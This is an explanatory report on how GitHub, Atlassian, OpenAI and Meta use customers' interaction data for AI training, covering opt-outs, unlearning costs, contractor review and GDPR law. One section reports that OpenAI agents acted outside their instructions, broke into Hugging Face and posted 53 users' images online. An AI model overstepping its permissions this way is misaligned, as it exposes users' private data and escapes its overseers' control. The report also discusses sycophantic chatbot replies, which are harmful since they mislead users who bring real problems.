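Much of this is material the programmer never deliberately sent to Copilot. GitHub may share it with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. It excludes data from the Business and Enterprise plans and from "enterprise-owned repositories".

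GitHub argues that training on real interactions helps its models learn how programmers work and suggest more accurate and secure code. Its main evidence is a test with employees of Microsoft, its parent company. After GitHub began training on their interactions, programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub also points out that other companies train on user interactions.

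GitHub gave no figures, and programmers sometimes accept code and then delete it, so the result is only modest evidence of better code. The test also shows that GitHub could improve Copilot without using customers' data. GitHub says real-world data can help with a wider range of work, which is plausible, since Microsoft's staff are unlikely to write the same kinds of software as students or hobbyists. GitHub also planned to add its own employees' data. In its announcement, it didn't mention whether employees of either company could refuse.

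### One programmer's setting, another person's code

GitHub doesn't train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is simply stored there. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot reads some of the code, and GitHub may train on what it reads.

Suppose Priya and Tom write an app together in a private repository, and both have personal Copilot plans. Priya has opted out of training and Tom hasn't. If Tom asks Copilot to fix a function Priya wrote, her code becomes part of his prompt, and GitHub may train on it because Priya's setting covers only her own use of Copilot.

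The more people work on a project, the less one person's opt-out protects it. If five people use Copilot on the same code and each independently has an 80% chance of having opted out, the chance that all five have is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%.

Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users who don't opt out grant the company and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. But a user can't license someone else's code just by having it open in an editor, and an employee usually can't license an employer's code.

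The exclusion for enterprise-owned repositories should protect a large company's code even when an employee opens it with a personal plan. It is less clear what happens to a client's code on a freelancer's account, or to company code that an employee has copied into their own repository. Neither announcement mentions a setting that would let the owner of an ordinary private repository keep it out of training for everyone who works on it. GitHub must already check who owns a repository to apply the enterprise exclusion, so it could probably offer such a setting.

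Without such a setting, employers have to rely on rules for their staff. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows personal Copilot plans on university code only if the user has turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. But the university can't easily check the setting on a personal account, and if a user opts out late, GitHub promises only to stop collecting data from then on.

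### Atlassian's plans and defaults

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks and bugs, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its AI assistant, Rovo, searches and summarises both. In its October 2025 terms, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use prompts or answers to train or improve its AI features across customers. In April 2026, it announced it would start using customers' data to improve its products for everyone.

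Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* confirms that the change took effect on 17 August 2026. The change first applied to Jira, Confluence, the help-desk product Jira Service Management, and shared tools such as Rovo. Atlassian is excluding its other products, including Trello and Bitbucket, until it adds settings for them.

Atlassian divides the data into in-app data and metadata. In-app data is what people write, such as Confluence pages and the titles, descriptions and comments of Jira tasks. Most of it has nothing to do with AI until Atlassian trains on it. Metadata includes measurements of that content and phrases and topics that many customers share.

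An organisation's most expensive active plan determines its defaults, which Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* sets out:

| Highest plan | In-app data | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, can be switched off | On, no opt-out |
| Premium | Off, can be switched on | On, no opt-out |
| Enterprise | Off, can be switched on | On, can be switched off |

Several outside accounts of Atlassian's policy were partly wrong. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying customers could opt out, which is true of metadata but not of in-app data. Seibert Group, which advises Atlassian's customers, wrote that both settings are off by default on the Enterprise plan, but the metadata setting is on by default. GitLab's *Atlassian will train on your data* (2026) described the whole change as on by default for all cloud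 customers, although Premium and Enterprise customers' in-app data is excluded unless they switch it on. GitLab also listed Bitbucket among the products whose data is used for training, which Atlassian denies. GitLab competes with both Atlassian and GitHub, and its article ends by inviting readers to try its product.

One plan sets the default for the whole organisation, so a company with free Confluence and a Premium trial of Jira gets the Premium default during the trial. An Enterprise customer that moves to a cheaper plan can no longer change the metadata setting, and Atlassian turns it on after giving the customer 30 days to review the new settings.

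According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, some organisations can't take part, including government customers, some financial firms, and organisations covered by the American health privacy law HIPAA. Schools and universities are not excluded, even if they are government-run.

The day after Atlassian emailed customers in April, Long (2026) complained in *Data Contribution for AI*, a thread on Atlassian's forum, that the opt-out instructions referred to a page that didn't exist yet. Long suspected that Atlassian hoped customers would forget. An employee replied that the settings would be available by 19 May and that Atlassian would send a reminder that day. Once the settings appeared, customers had about three months to act, which is reasonable notice for an administrator who reads such emails.

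### What metadata contains

Atlassian's metadata includes what it calls content attributes. *What types of data does my organization contribute?* lists examples such as the end date of a sprint (a short period of planned work), the response times a help desk has promised, and a readability score for a Confluence page. Content attributes also include labels that software assigns after analysing the text, such as "sales work item".

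The other kind of metadata, common patterns, comes partly from prompts and answers in Rovo Chat. Atlassian extracts phrases and topics that many customers use, such as "vacation policy", and leaves out rare ones that might be unique to one organisation. A secret project name should be excluded, though Atlassian doesn't publish how many customers must use a phrase before it counts as common.

So customers on three of the four plans can keep their documents out of training, but they can't stop Atlassian from learning from their conversations with its chatbot. Atlassian takes much less than the full conversation, but it expects this data, a form of implicit feedback, to help Rovo learn which follow-up questions and sequences of steps lead to a finished task.

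Two Atlassian partners disagree about how much metadata reveals. Seibert Group considers it low-risk for most organisations. HONICON argues in *We Need to Talk About Data Protection, Atlassian!* that sprint dates and task sizes show how fast a company's teams work and under what pressure. HONICON also objects that Atlassian aggregates data "at the customer level", so that each company remains visible as a unit. This misreads Atlassian on common patterns, because Atlassian says that the aggregated data is no longer associated with any individual customer.

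HONICON has a stronger case on content attributes. Atlassian aggregates these attributes before using them in its products, but it also promises to remove a customer's attributes within 90 days of an opt-out. To do that, it must keep a version it can trace to the customer.

### Why deleting a record doesn't undo training

Atlassian promises more than most companies to customers who change their minds. In *Understand data contribution*, it commits to removing their in-app data from its training datasets within 30 days and their content attributes within 90, and to retraining any models trained on the data. GitLab and *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (Carey, 2026) both reported that Atlassian would retrain within 90 days, but Atlassian's documentation sets no deadline for retraining.

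Deleting a record from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The developer also can't simply subtract the record's effect, because that record can change the effect of later ones. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each training record. A record of 8 moves it to 4, and a second record of 4 leaves it there. If the first customer withdraws, subtracting the 4 points its record added gives 0, but training on the second record alone would have given 2.

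Training may adjust a language model's billions of parameters hundreds of thousands of times, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. The dependable way to remove a record's effect is to go back to a version of the model that wasn't trained on it and repeat the later training without it. If Atlassian instead kept the existing parameters and trained further on the remaining data, much of the effect could survive. Atlassian doesn't specify in its help pages which method it means by "retrain".

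### What retraining costs

The cost depends mainly on how early the record entered training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Assuming a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 33 chip-hours and costs about $100. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 500,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.5 million. The largest models cost far more. After either fine-tuning or pre-training, staff must test the new version before releasing it.

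A company that adds customers' data only in a late, short stage of training can therefore afford to honour withdrawals. Atlassian mentions training its search model on metadata, and search models are usually much smaller than the models behind chatbots, which makes Atlassian's promise more believable. Keeping the same promise would be very expensive for a developer that mixed users' chats into the pre-training of its largest model.

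Atlassian can also combine withdrawals. About 300,000 organisations use its cloud products, according to Carey. If one in 1,000 withdrew each month, Atlassian would receive about 300 withdrawals, or ten a day. Retraining after each one would be impractical, but a single monthly run could leave out the data of all 300. The cost of retraining would then hardly depend on how many customers withdrew, though a customer who just missed a run would wait a month for the next.

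Another way to save money is to divide customers into, say, ten groups, train a separate model on each group's data, and combine the models' answers. A withdrawal then affects only one model. But each model learns from a tenth of the data, which may make it worse, and the savings shrink as more customers withdraw. Ten withdrawals spread at random would affect six or seven of the ten models on average, and 300 would almost certainly affect all of them.

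### What approximate unlearning can show

A developer can also try to remove a record's effect without retraining the model, which researchers call approximate unlearning. One method trains the existing model to give the withdrawn text a lower probability, while also training it on other text so that it doesn't forget everything else. This can take a tiny fraction of the work of retraining.

It is hard to show that unlearning worked. The right comparison is with a model that was never trained on the record, but a developer that had such a model could just use it. In practice, developers might prompt the model to complete a sentence from the withdrawn document, or check whether it assigns the document a higher probability than similar ones it has never seen. If the model completes the sentence with details that only the document contained, the unlearning has failed. A model that passes this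 test might still produce the details in response to a differently worded question, or after a little more training on related text.

Unlearning can also overcorrect. Suppose a model that never saw a company's product plan would give a sentence from it a probability of one in a million, but the unlearned model gives that sentence one in a billion. An attacker could infer from the unusually low probability that the plan was once in the training data.

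Approximate unlearning can make a model less likely to repeat a document, which may be all a worried customer needs, but it can't prove that the document no longer influences the model. Proper retraining gives a much stronger guarantee, but the customer has to trust the developer's records of which data it left out and which older models it has stopped using.

Even if Atlassian fully retrained its models, it could still keep common patterns, and other data it has separated from individual customers, for up to seven years. After a customer opts out, Atlassian stops looking for new patterns in that customer's old data, but it can't withdraw the customer's share of an existing pattern if de-identification has removed the record of who contributed.

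### OpenAI's offer to business customers

OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. For API data, only an owner of the customer's account can turn on sharing, either for the whole organisation or for chosen projects, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

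OpenAI gives eligible organisations free tokens for the API traffic they share with it. Depending on how much they already use the API, they get 250,000 or 1 million tokens a day on its larger models, and ten times as many on smaller ones. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a million free tokens a day on the larger models would be worth up to $1,825 a year. OpenAI receives full prompts and answers, which reveal far more than the metadata Atlassian requires from customers on its cheaper plans.

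The owner who accepts also confirms that they have the "appropriate permissions", and OpenAI asks organisations not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. This is easy for a project that uses only made-up test data, but much harder for a furniture shop that runs its customer service chatbot on the API. Customers will type in their addresses and complaints, and may mention that they need a different chair after a back operation. If the owner switches on sharing for that project, the shop gets the free tokens and OpenAI gets the conversations. The customers aren't paid and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

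### Deciding for employees and their customers

Employers have a good claim to decide what happens to their own plans, code and procedures. Separate opt-outs for each employee would also be hard to apply to shared work. If ten people edit a Confluence page and one opts out, removing that person's sentences would still leave colleagues' replies to what they wrote. And an administrator can protect the whole company at once, which GitHub's individual setting can't do for Priya and Tom.

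But company systems also contain information about people. A Jira task may record that an employee is off sick, and a help-desk request may describe a customer's debts. The employer may own these records, but that doesn't make the private information in them the employer's to share. Only organisation administrators can see or change Atlassian's setting, so other employees can't check it.

Atlassian's contracts make the customer responsible for permission. In its customer agreement of 1 October, Atlassian (2026) requires customers to make all disclosures and obtain all consents necessary for it to use their data. Under its data processing addendum, a contract on personal data that took effect with the August change, Atlassian (2026) treats a customer's settings as instructions and refers anyone who asks about their personal data back to the customer. An employee who objects to the use of metadata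 must therefore raise it with their employer, but an employer on a Standard plan can't switch it off, and the setting still counts as the employer's instruction.

Seibert Group argues that this arrangement doesn't fit European data protection law. The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. Atlassian normally acts as its customers' processor. Seibert Group says Atlassian becomes a controller when it trains its own AI for its own commercial purposes, and then needs a separate legal basis. HONICON leans toward the same view but calls the question unresolved. Atlassian says the change doesn't affect how it supports customers' compliance.

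Atlassian's addendum sets a high standard for de-identification. The data Atlassian uses to improve products generally must not reasonably allow anyone to single out a person or infer anything about them. Atlassian's help pages describe removing direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, and mention further controls against re-identification without explaining them. Removing names alone would not meet the addendum's standard, because the events described in the data can still identify someone.

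The contractual standard also protects only individuals. A description of an unreleased product could easily meet that standard because it contains no information about any person. An organisation that wants to protect business secrets has to rely on the settings.

Atlassian lets administrators exclude particular Confluence spaces and Jira projects from in-app sharing, so a company could leave out personnel files and customer requests and tell staff what it still shares. Administrators need to review these exclusions regularly, because a new space in an existing product follows the organisation's general setting from the day someone creates it.

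### Whether control should depend on price

Atlassian told Carey that "richer, more diverse customer data" would help it build better AI for its customers, and stressed that all of them can fully opt out of sharing in-app data. That is a fair point, since in-app data is the most sensitive material. A free product also has to be funded somehow, and de-identified statistics may seem little to ask in return.

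The argument is weaker for Standard and Premium customers, who already pay. Atlassian also can't easily claim technical difficulty, because it has already built a metadata switch for Enterprise customers. According to GitLab, the Enterprise plan requires at least 801 users, which would exclude most small firms. GitLab concludes that data protection has become "a purchasing decision". It says it doesn't train on customer data under any plan, which suits its sales pitch but also shows that a company can sell this kind of software without such training.

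HONICON, which sells advice on alternatives to Atlassian, objects that a customer's budget has little to do with how sensitive its data is. Its examples are a small law firm with client matters in Jira and a charity that keeps records about vulnerable people. Both might be on a Standard plan, where even in-app data is shared until an administrator turns sharing off. A large manufacturer on an Enterprise plan, which may have more lawyers and administrators to read the terms, has its documents excluded by default.

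GitHub also treats business and individual customers differently, but everyone on an individual plan has the same right to refuse, including people who pay nothing. Price affects the default at both companies, but at Atlassian it also determines whether a customer can refuse part of the data collection.

Atlassian's defaults may also work against its stated aim. If most customers keep them, its in-app data will come mainly from organisations on the two cheapest plans, and its AI will learn little from the documents of the large companies that pay the most. Offering every customer a discount for sharing, with both settings off until they accept, would help Atlassian recruit these companies. It would also give employers a financial reason to share information about their staff and customers, who would still have no say in the decision.

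## ChatGPT users as trainers: the contractors who read their chats

People with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training, but those who don't may not realise that strangers could read their chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and judge ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI calls this work Project Lily internally.

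### What the leak shows

Cox obtained leaked internal documents and some of the real prompts, and interviewed someone who works with them. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. The prompts sometimes contain sensitive personal information, and a contractor may see a whole conversation.

Cox asked the worker whether users know that people are reading their chats. The worker said no, adding that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" doing it. This is only an informed guess, because a reviewer reads chats but has no obvious way to ask users what they know.

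Contractors rate ChatGPT's answers and write criticisms of them. In a hypothetical example, a user whose partner has just left her asks whether to text him tonight. ChatGPT replies, "I've been there too, and your instinct is right." The user might give this answer a thumbs-up, but a contractor could object to the first half because a chatbot has never been through a breakup, and to the second because it approves her plan without asking about it.

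So contractors judge ChatGPT's responses to problems that users bring. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, since ChatGPT isn't flattering the contractor. It also avoids the main weakness of the thumbs ratings behind the April 2025 update. But the contractor has to read the conversation, and the chats where flattery does the most harm are often the ones people would least want a stranger to see.

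OpenAI could avoid some of this by paying people to write prompts instead. An actor can write a convincing message about a breakup, but probably not the 40 messages that a distressed person sends over three nights. Asking real users to volunteer conversations would be better, though people would rarely offer chats they are ashamed of. Neither method fully replaces reading ordinary chats, which is an argument for telling users clearly that contractors may read theirs.

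### What reviewers can still learn about a user

Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before they receive a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI uses a masking model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, and warns on its own page about the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and mask too little when it has limited context.

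Even a very good filter will miss something in many long conversations. Suppose a chat contains ten identifying details and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It would catch all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so about four in ten such chats would reach a contractor with at least one detail visible. If the filter had a 99% chance of catching each detail, about one in ten still would.

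Reviewers may also see a summary of the user's saved memories. Constantin reports that this summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A user who is careful in one conversation could therefore still be recognisable from things they typed months ago.

For example, a summary might describe someone who lives in a town of 20,000 people, keeps bees and teaches at a school. If one resident in 200 keeps bees, that leaves 100 people, and if one beekeeper in 50 is a teacher, it leaves two. This could happen even if the filter masked every name and phone number correctly. A summary that gives only a country would reveal much less, but other details in the conversation might still help identify the person.

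Contractors may need the summary because ChatGPT may have used those memories in its answer, and a contractor who can't see them can't tell whether it used them well. OpenAI could still show only the notes relevant to that answer, leaving out, for example, a note about the user's beekeeping when a contractor is checking a reply about a breakup for flattery.

### Where OpenAI told users

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had already found human review for training in OpenAI's policies of May 2025, so the practice wasn't secret. But they were researchers studying 28 documents, which most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users are unlikely to do. In Europe, the company that collects the data also has a legal duty to inform people.

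Other companies do this too. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, and Constantin reports that it does so for users who turn on the training setting, after removing account identifiers. The setting was already on in the 2025 pop-up, so users could opt in just by clicking "Accept". Google tells Gemini users plainly that humans review some saved chats.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that September, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Cox's report doesn't establish how many conversations the contractors have read.

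### The 53 images

On 25 September, 11 days after Cox's report, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The company found the posts during a review of agents that had acted outside their instructions, which it began after some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills (2026) called the incident the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents*.

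According to Mills, the agents sent data out of OpenAI's "internal training and testing systems", and the 53 leaked images came from users who had not opted out of training. The images were therefore eligible for training, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it had trained a model on them, or was doing so, when they leaked.

The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story, attributes the agents' access to the images to OpenAI's use of anonymised user data in part of its training process, citing the company, former employees and outside researchers. This doesn't explain what task the agents were doing, whether the images were training examples or test material, or why the agents posted them. One plausible explanation is that an agent needed a web link to pass an image to another tool, and uploaded the image to get one.

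OpenAI wouldn't say when the agents posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. The links weren't publicly listed, so a stranger was unlikely to find them, but anyone with an unlisted link can usually open it. The company got hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." OpenAI also explained that it removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. Removing these from a photograph may still leave most of what its owner would want to protect, such as a face, a living room or a lung scan.

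OpenAI said it can't link the images back to accounts. This protects the users from anyone who gets into the training systems, but it also means the company can't look up the people affected and warn them.

The images leaked when software that could reach both the internet and files on OpenAI's systems moved them. No model had to learn something private and repeat it later, which is what people usually worry about. OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the risk may be lower now. Agents with access to user data don't need an open internet connection for most training, and cutting that connection would protect people better than a more accurate filter.

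### Training a model without knowing it

Suppose a contractor reviews the chat Ruth used to write an email to her manager about missing a Saturday shift. Both the contractor and Ruth have then helped to improve ChatGPT. The contractor agreed to rate answers for money and knows what to look for. Ruth only wanted help with her email, but she supplied a realistic request, a retry, and an edit showing what was wrong with the draft. She may not know that she contributed anything, what OpenAI wanted it for, or that a contractor was paid to read it.

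The contractor can also stop working, and the company then gets no more ratings from them. Ruth can opt out if she knows the company trains on her chats, but opting out only affects new conversations.

Research on what users know consists largely of interviews. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States. Some mistakenly believed that the rules protecting what patients tell a therapist also protected what they told a chatbot. People who believe this are unlikely to expect a contractor to read their chats. The sample is too small to estimate how many ChatGPT users share the misunderstanding.

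Knowing about the risk doesn't necessarily make people careful. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users, who weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, often with wrong ideas about how the systems worked. Chatbots' human-like manner also encouraged people to disclose more. If Project Lily succeeds in making ChatGPT seem less human, people might confide in it less.

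To measure how much a clear notice would change what people write, which interviews can't do, a company could show a random half of its new users a line such as "A person may read this chat to improve our models" and compare the two groups. It could count how many users opt out and how often chats include names or health details, without anyone reading the chats. OpenAI already runs A/B tests on new models, so this test would be easy to set up.

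The result would be worth publishing either way, but the company may not like it. Chats are valuable for training because people write them as if nobody were watching, so the data would become less useful if the notice made users hide their real problems. If the notice made no difference, the company would have little excuse for leaving it out.

### The case for treating data as labour

Economists proposed paying for this kind of contribution before ChatGPT existed. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) wrote that technology companies mostly treat users' data as capital, a by-product of online activity that belongs to whoever collects it. They contrasted this with treating data as labour, which would give the people who produce it a share of the income from it.

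Their argument is partly about fairness. If AI systems learn from people and then do some of those people's work, the owners gain and the people who supplied the examples may lose income. The argument is also about quality. People who get nothing for their data have no particular reason to make it good, whereas paid contributors might correct an answer carefully or explain what was wrong with it. This fits with how rarely Google's programmers and Meta's users leave ratings.

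The paper also argues that individuals can't get a fair price alone, because a few large platforms buy most of the data. Economists call a market dominated by one buyer a monopsony, and a monopsony in a labour market pushes wages down. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore wanted large institutions, such as unions of data workers, to counter the platforms' power.

The word "labour" fits some records better than others. Ruth would have edited her email whether or not OpenAI was collecting edits, so she did no extra work. Her edits look more like a by-product than a job, which weakens the claim that OpenAI owes her a wage for her time. Who should get the money is still unsettled, though, because businesses often sell by-products, as sawmills do with sawdust.

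A user who explains why an answer is wrong is closer to doing a job, since companies pay contractors to write much the same thing. The explanation may help the user get a better answer, but a detailed comment attached to a thumbs-down mostly helps the company.

A harder problem is that some of the information in Ruth's chat belongs to other people, including her father's diagnosis. If OpenAI paid her for the chat, she would be selling information about her father's health and would have a reason to include more of it next time. Treating data as labour gives users a stronger claim, but it doesn't help the people they write about.

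### Whether the service is the payment

The usual reply is that companies already compensate users with the service. Running a chatbot is expensive, hundreds of millions of people use one for free, and their data helps improve the next version. Many users would probably accept that exchange if companies offered it plainly, because help with homework or a letter to the council is worth far more to most people than the few dollars their chats might fetch.

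However, people on the free plan can opt out of having their chats used for training and still use ChatGPT for free, so OpenAI doesn't require them to let it train on their chats in exchange for the service.

OpenAI also enrols paying subscribers by default, and theirs is an even harder case. At $20 a month, a subscriber who never opens the settings gives the company $240 a year and all their eligible chats, while a free user who opts out gives it neither. Subscribers get a better product for their money but nothing extra for their data, since those who opt out pay the same price.

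If training data keeps the price down for everyone, as OpenAI could argue, then subscribers who share their chats are subsidising those who don't. Better service is similarly weak compensation, because people who refused to share and people who join next year also get the improved model. It is a real benefit, and few would object if users had agreed to pool their chats for it. But paying subscribers whom OpenAI enrolled by default have made no such agreement, and the company keeps the profits.

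OpenAI can't use organisations' API data by default, so it gives free tokens to those that share it. So it has already accepted that some interaction data is worth paying for, and it can keep track of who contributed.

An obvious remedy is to offer subscribers the same kind of deal, for example $2 off a $20 plan for turning training on, but those who declined would then pay $2 more for privacy. People with little money would be more likely to accept the discount, though a law student in debt has at least as much to keep private as a partner in a law firm. This may be tolerable if the discount is small, but a large one would make privacy depend on income, much as control over metadata depends on the subscription plan at Atlassian.

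### Payment by the token

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that a parent filed a complaint on 13 October for two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The parent argues that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors because California law doesn't let them make this kind of contract, so OpenAI had no right to the children's data. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used this data to train its models, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

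The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" on the terms while under 18 and has given ChatGPT at least one token since November 2022. Among other remedies, the plaintiffs ask for a stake in OpenAI, or its value in cash, in proportion to the tokens each child contributed. They compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes the victim for the wine.

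No court has ruled on any of this. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day and also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent. The parent's claim is about taking something without permission, so it could succeed even if nobody regards chatting as work.

The amount each person would receive might disappoint the children. The complaint values OpenAI at over $1 trillion and puts its user count at a billion. If a court decided that 1% of that value came from users' chats, and everyone had contributed equally, each person's share would be about $10. At 10%, it would be about $100. Both percentages are guesses that nobody outside OpenAI could easily check.

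Tokens are also a poor measure of what a contribution is worth. A user who pastes in someone else's 120,000-token novel for a summary would earn 4,000 times as much as a mathematician who points out an error in 30 tokens. If OpenAI paid future users by the token, people would set up programs to chat all day. Paying for ratings would have a similar effect and give the owners of fake accounts a second reason to falsify feedback.

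### What a union of users could bargain for

A group could in theory get better terms than any one user. How much better depends on how quickly extra data becomes less useful. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing chats adds $100 million to a model's value. With 100 million contributors, the chats are worth $800 million, or $8 a person. But if one person leaves, the company loses only about 43 cents, so it has no reason to offer that person more.

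A union of ordinary users would need almost everyone to join before it could do serious damage by withholding chats. If 90% of the contributors left together, the company would still have 10 million, and its data would lose only one-eighth of its value, or $100 million. The union would have more power if its members also stopped using the product, because the company would then lose subscriptions too.

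Small groups with unusual knowledge could do better. A developer can't replace 5,000 speakers of a small language, or 500 specialist nurses, with a million more ordinary users, although the calculation treats all contributors as interchangeable. These groups are also easier to organise, and may already have an association that could negotiate for them. They would need legal advice first, because competition law generally stops independent sellers from agreeing on a price, and exceptions for unions mostly protect employees.

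A union may do better to ask for privacy protections than for money. Payments would come to a few dollars a year per user, and most users would gain more from a rule that contractors never see their memory summaries, or that agents with internet access can't open their photos. The union could also demand notice before human review and a way to exclude single conversations. These terms would cost a company less than paying hundreds of millions of people, and some would also protect Ruth's father, which a payment would not.

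## Meta in Europe: consent, legitimate interest and the right to object

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal bases for using personal data, and a company needs one of them whatever its terms of service allow. The two that matter most for AI training are the person's consent and the company's legitimate interest, which doesn't require the company to ask first. Meta relied on legitimate interest to train its models on Europeans' data, and a dispute followed over how much that basis allows.

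### The pause and the restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train a language model on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The commission is Meta's lead data protection regulator in the EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. The commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan that June. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, how the law applies to AI models, and the Board answered in December.

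Meta returned with a revised plan. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had agreed to notify all users, give them more time, make its objection form easier to use, and filter and de-identify the data. The regulator didn't stop Meta from starting on 27 May 2025, but it required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked.

Meta's notice to users about AI training, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces from a later court judgment, covered public information they had shared "since you created your account". For someone who joined Facebook in 2008, that could mean 17 years of public posts. Devdiscourse's *German Consumer Rights Group Loses Bid Against Meta's AI Training* reported that Meta also planned to train on users' interactions, which meant the questions people asked its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta excluded public posts from the accounts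 of under-18s and private messages, according to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025).

Users could keep their old posts out of the training by sending the form or making the posts private. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that they had to do so before the training began. It also doubted that training a model was compatible with people's original reason for posting, which was to socialise.

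### What consent would have required

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

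Several designs AI companies have used would fail this test. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had its switch preset to On, so it could not have obtained valid consent from anyone who just clicked "Accept". One Cursor user complained that the installer wouldn't continue until new users ticked a data-sharing box, which would mean their consent wasn't freely given. A single agreement to "improve our services" is probably not specific enough to cover both product statistics and training.

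A company that asks for consent has to treat people who don't respond as having refused, whereas a company that relies on legitimate interest can include them unless they object. That probably explains why every company in King and colleagues' study that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. A switch that is on by default doesn't obtain consent, but it can still be lawful in Europe as a way to object, if the company can justify the training under the legitimate interest test.

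### The test for legitimate interest

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) sets out a three-step test for relying on legitimate interest. The company must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The EDPB doesn't rank consent above legitimate interest. But the law firm CMS points out in its *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that developers can't treat legitimate interest as the default basis and have to demonstrate that they pass the test.

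The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test on 23 May, four days before Meta's start date. It refused an injunction that the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had requested on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI. On necessity, it reasoned that training requires large amounts of data, which nobody can anonymise completely and reliably, according to Facultas.

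The court also found that the balance of interests favoured Meta. Mondaq lists the main factors: Meta used only adults' accounts and only what people had chosen to publish, it removed details such as addresses and number plates, and it had announced the plan in 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court also thought that an average user could object easily and had about six weeks to do so.

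The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine a person's data from different services. The court rejected this argument too, because Meta wasn't combining data from Facebook and Instagram to learn about any particular user.

Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, considers the Cologne court's reasons important for any company that wants to train AI on users' data. The reasons are a useful guide for companies that train on public posts, but a chatbot company can't argue that people had published the data themselves, which was a major part of the court's reasoning.

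### One private chat and one thumbs-up

Suppose Ruth, who asked a chatbot for help with an email about missing a Saturday shift, lives in Cork, and that the developer relies on legitimate interest to train on her chat.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* explains that, under the Opinion, a company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. "Making our chatbot better at writing emails" would easily meet these requirements. Anthropic's stated interest in a positive impact on society might not be clear enough.

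Necessity is harder to show, because the developer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. One option is to train only on chats from people who have agreed. The developer might answer that volunteers aren't typical users, which is a fair point but would need evidence. The developer could also remove the reason Ruth gave for missing her shift. A model can learn to write a short, polite email to a manager without being trained on the fact that the sender's father has started chemotherapy, so that detail is unnecessary even if the rest of the chat is needed.

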